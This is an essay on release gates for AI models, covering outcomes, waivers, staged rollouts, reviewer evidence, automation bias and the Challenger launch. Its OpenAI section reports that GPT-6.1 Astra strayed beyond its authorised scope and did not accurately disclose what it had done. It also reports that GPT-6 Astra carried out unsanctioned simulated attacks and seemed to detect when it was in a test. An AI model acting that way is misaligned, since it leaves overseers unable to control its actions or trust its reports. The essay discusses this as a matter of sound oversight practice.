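| Order a specified test | The model must answer 1,000 new questions | It needs 919 correct answers, and anything less means no release |
| Limit the release | Only the company's own staff can use the assistant, or it refuses tax questions | The permitted users and functions, and the test that would lift the limit |
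| Release in stages | The new version goes to 5% of customers first | The number of answers to check, the rollback limit and who is watching |
| Grant a waiver | The supplier is switching off the current model on Friday, so the team uses the new one for 14 days while testing continues | The missing evidence, the expiry date and what replaces the model if it still hasn't passed |
| Refuse | Six of the 16 mistakes gave customers invented legal deadlines | The reason, and what would have to change before the team resubmits the model |

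Canale's scheme also has five outcomes: go, go with reservations, rework, suspend and no-go. "Rework" means the project itself has to change, while "suspend" means it is waiting for something else. This distinction would help a release team, because engineers need to know whether to repair the model or wait for a test.

**Removing a function** can turn a borderline model into a good one. Suppose 30 of the 200 questions are about tax, and the model gets 12 of those wrong but only four of the other 170. Without the tax questions, it scores 166 out of 170, or 97.6%, with an interval from 94.1% to 99.1%. A version that refuses tax questions may therefore be good enough to deploy, but the team needs to test it on new questions first, because the reviewer chose the exclusion after seeing the mistakes, which can inflate the score. The team also needs to check that the restricted version actually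 refuses tax questions.

A reviewer could also limit an agent's autonomy by approving it at a lower level than the team requested. Tuan and Sanyal define four levels of autonomy, from an agent that only makes recommendations to one that acts freely within set boundaries and reports afterwards.

**A staged release** needs a low rollback limit, since the team can easily return to the previous version. Suppose the team checks the first 500 answers that customers receive and withdraws the new version if more than 50 are wrong. A model with a true accuracy of 88% would exceed the limit about 91% of the time, and one at 92% about 5% of the time. Customers would still receive about 60 wrong answers from the weaker model, so staging is suitable when the company can correct mistakes afterwards, but not when the concern is dangerous capabilities.

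### A gate that sent most cases to review

In *Scalable Oversight*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Retolaza Ardanaz (2026) tested a gate on summaries of customer calls at KPN, a Dutch telecoms company. The gate sorts individual summaries, not model releases, but it has the same three outcomes. Human review of 45 summaries passed 12, failed 20 and left 13 undecided.

Two automatic measures scored how well each summary matched its call. UIEFID checks each piece of information in the summary against the transcript. QAFactEval turns the summary's claims into questions and compares the answers from the summary with those from the transcript. Retolaza Ardanaz used the 32 clear cases to look for a cut-off on each measure that would catch at least 80% of the bad summaries while failing no more than 25% of the good ones.

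Neither measure had such a cut-off, so the thesis used the cut-offs that agreed best with the human labels. The QAFactEval cut-off caught 16 of the 20 bad summaries but also failed seven of the 12 good ones. The UIEFID cut-off was zero and caught none of the bad summaries. The cut-offs were also unstable. In 300 random resamples of the cases, the middle 90% of the QAFactEval cut-offs ran from 0.01 to 4.64.

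The gate sent a summary to a person if either score was within 0.02 of its cut-off, or if it passed only one of the two measures. Of the 45 summaries, the gate passed a few automatically, failed none and sent the rest to review. Retolaza Ardanaz concludes that the gate mainly routes cases to people as a precaution and doesn't sharply separate good summaries from bad ones.

No summary failed automatically because the cut-offs made it impossible to fail one for inaccuracy, however bad it was. A UIEFID score can't be below zero, so every summary passes that measure. A summary that fails QAFactEval has therefore still passed one of the two measures, and it goes to a person. A team should check for this before it treats a lack of automatic blocks as a sign that its models are good.

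Some of the referrals were probably unavoidable, since human review also left 13 of the 45 summaries undecided. But sending most cases to people can defeat the purpose of a gate. Canale shows that automating most of a review process can increase the total work. Suppose people used to spend an hour on each of 100 cases, and a gate now settles 80 of them. If the other 20 are the hard ones and take four hours each, and the gate takes 25 hours to maintain, the total rises from 100 hours to 105. A team that uses the cost-based rule should include this time in its cost of a review.

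### What the reviewer needs

A reviewer who receives only the words "92%, inconclusive" can do little except guess. They should have:

- the score, number of questions and interval for every required criterion, including those the model passed
- every earlier attempt, including failed tests and rejected checkpoints
- the wrong answers themselves, with a sample of the right ones
- a comparison with the version now in use
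- known problems with the test, such as an unreliable LLM judge
- a description of who will use the model and which limits the engineers can actually enforce

Canale would add the applicable policy version and the reviewer's mandate, meaning the decisions that person has authority to make. In his scheme, an approval that exceeds the mandate counts as a failed review. The decision record has to include the findings, the evidence and any required actions. The policy should also state what happens if the evidence changes during the review. For example, if engineers edit the prompt on the second day, the reviewer may need to start again.

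The reviewer should know the product well enough to judge its mistakes, have the power to delay its launch, and have no bonus that depends on the launch date. Tuan and Sanyal warn that human review creates bottlenecks and leaves the checking to people who may lack expertise. They don't measure either problem, and their own gate sends mid-range scores to an authorised person. But the warning is a good reason to choose reviewers by their expertise. A security specialist should review an inconclusive result on break-in tasks, and a tax adviser one on tax questions.

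A waiver should also need a second signature from someone outside the product team. Reviewers should not be able to overrule a proven failure. If they think the threshold is wrong, they can propose a different one for the next release.

### No decision means no release

A model waiting for review should stay out of production, just like one with a missing result. If models were released automatically after two days without an answer, they would be most likely to skip review when reviewers are busiest, and the people who want the release would have a reason to wait instead of supplying evidence. Some good updates will wait longer than they should, but urgent ones can get a waiver.

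The launch of the space shuttle Challenger is a case of the opposite default. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. They feared that the cold would stop the rubber seals in the booster joints from working and wanted to wait until the seals were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged the evidence. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

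Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the Challenger accident that the engineers had been expected to prove that launching was unsafe, when normally they had to show that it was safe. The evidence they presented the evening before the launch looked inconclusive because some seals had also been damaged in warm weather. The commission found a much clearer pattern when it included the flights without damage. All four launches with joints colder than 65°F had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. A reviewer therefore needs all the results, including those that look uninteresting.

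The commission also found that NASA had placed a formal constraint on launches because of earlier damage to the seals, and that the manager responsible had regularly waived it.

### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope or for how it reported its work to users. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model didn't always accurately disclose what it had done.

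In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Journal didn't name.

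OpenAI didn't let the improvement in laziness make up for the two shortfalls, which is how a gate with required criteria should work. Jain's published comments don't include the scores, the required level or who made the decision. The words "didn't quite" suggest a result near the threshold, but outsiders can't tell whether a written rule blocked the model or managers used their judgment. OpenAI plans to build later versions on the same base model, so in Canale's terms the outcome is closer to "rework" than to "no-go".

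Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI with taking its responsibilities seriously but argues that no private company should decide alone whether to release a model. OpenAI cancelled Astra 6.1 a day before its annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. A company with less money or a closer rival might have given in to that pressure. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

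Investors have reacted badly to talk of safety problems, so Jackson thinks publicity is unlikely to be the only reason OpenAI cancelled the launch, though some people will suspect that motive.

The released GPT-6 Astra provides stronger support for Jackson's argument. OpenAI reported that it stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These findings could both be true, because the two organisations ran different tests and the model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation. But a reviewer who saw only OpenAI's results would have had a misleadingly favourable picture.

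Outside authority matters most for decisions to release a model, because outsiders rarely need protection from a company's decision to withhold one. A regulator with a veto over release would provide the missing outside check without taking over the company's own review. Without access to the model and enough skilled staff to test it, the regulator would have to rely on the developer's evidence.

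### How much discretion to allow

The case for discretion is that an accuracy threshold doesn't account for how serious mistakes are. Two models that each make 16 mistakes in 200 answers get the same result, even if one misspells product names and the other gives customers the wrong dose of a medicine. A human reviewer would treat the two models differently.

An automatic measure may also suit one use and not another. In Retolaza Ardanaz's thesis, the built-in measure answerCorrectness perfectly separated acceptable from unacceptable summaries in a sample of 100 public cases. On the KPN summaries, its agreement with the human labels was 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two comparisons differed in other ways, so the gap isn't entirely due to the measure. But someone who knew what KPN needed from a summary would have had good reason to distrust the public result.

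The first argument against giving reviewers discretion is that commercial pressure favors release. Reviewers work alongside the people waiting for the release, but usually not alongside the people a bad model would harm. A reviewer who rejects a model is also visibly responsible for a missed launch date, while any accident the decision prevented goes unseen.

Reviewers may also defer to the software, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, while the others monitored the instruments themselves. When the computer failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for the unaided group. When the computer recommended an action that the instruments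 contradicted, the students who had it followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct grade 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

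Both studies involved quick judgments, whereas a release reviewer may have days and can ask for more evidence. A needs-human result also gives the reviewer no verdict to defer to, but a dashboard that shows 92% in green beside a 90% threshold comes close to giving one. The team could ask reviewers to read the model's wrong answers and record a first opinion before they see the score.

A long queue creates the opposite problem, because people stop paying attention to warnings. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of hospital software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions, and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Many of those decisions may have been correct, since such systems produce a lot of unimportant warnings, but a doctor who routinely dismisses alerts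 can easily dismiss an important one.

For the same reason, a team can't judge its reviewers by their approval rate. If 90% of the models they receive are good, a perfect reviewer approves 90% and a careless one approves everything. Over 20 cases, there is a 12% chance that all the models are good, in which case the two reviewers have identical records. A better check is to put models with known faults into the queue without telling the reviewers. Even this takes many cases, because a reviewer who catches all 20 planted faults could still be missing up to 14% of them.

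These problems justify giving reviewers more freedom to restrict a model than to release it. A reviewer should be able to refuse a model or limit its use on judgment alone, with a written reason. To release a model, they should have to name either the new evidence that changed the case or the limit that makes the remaining doubt acceptable. The score itself wouldn't qualify as new evidence, because it was already known when the model was sent for review.
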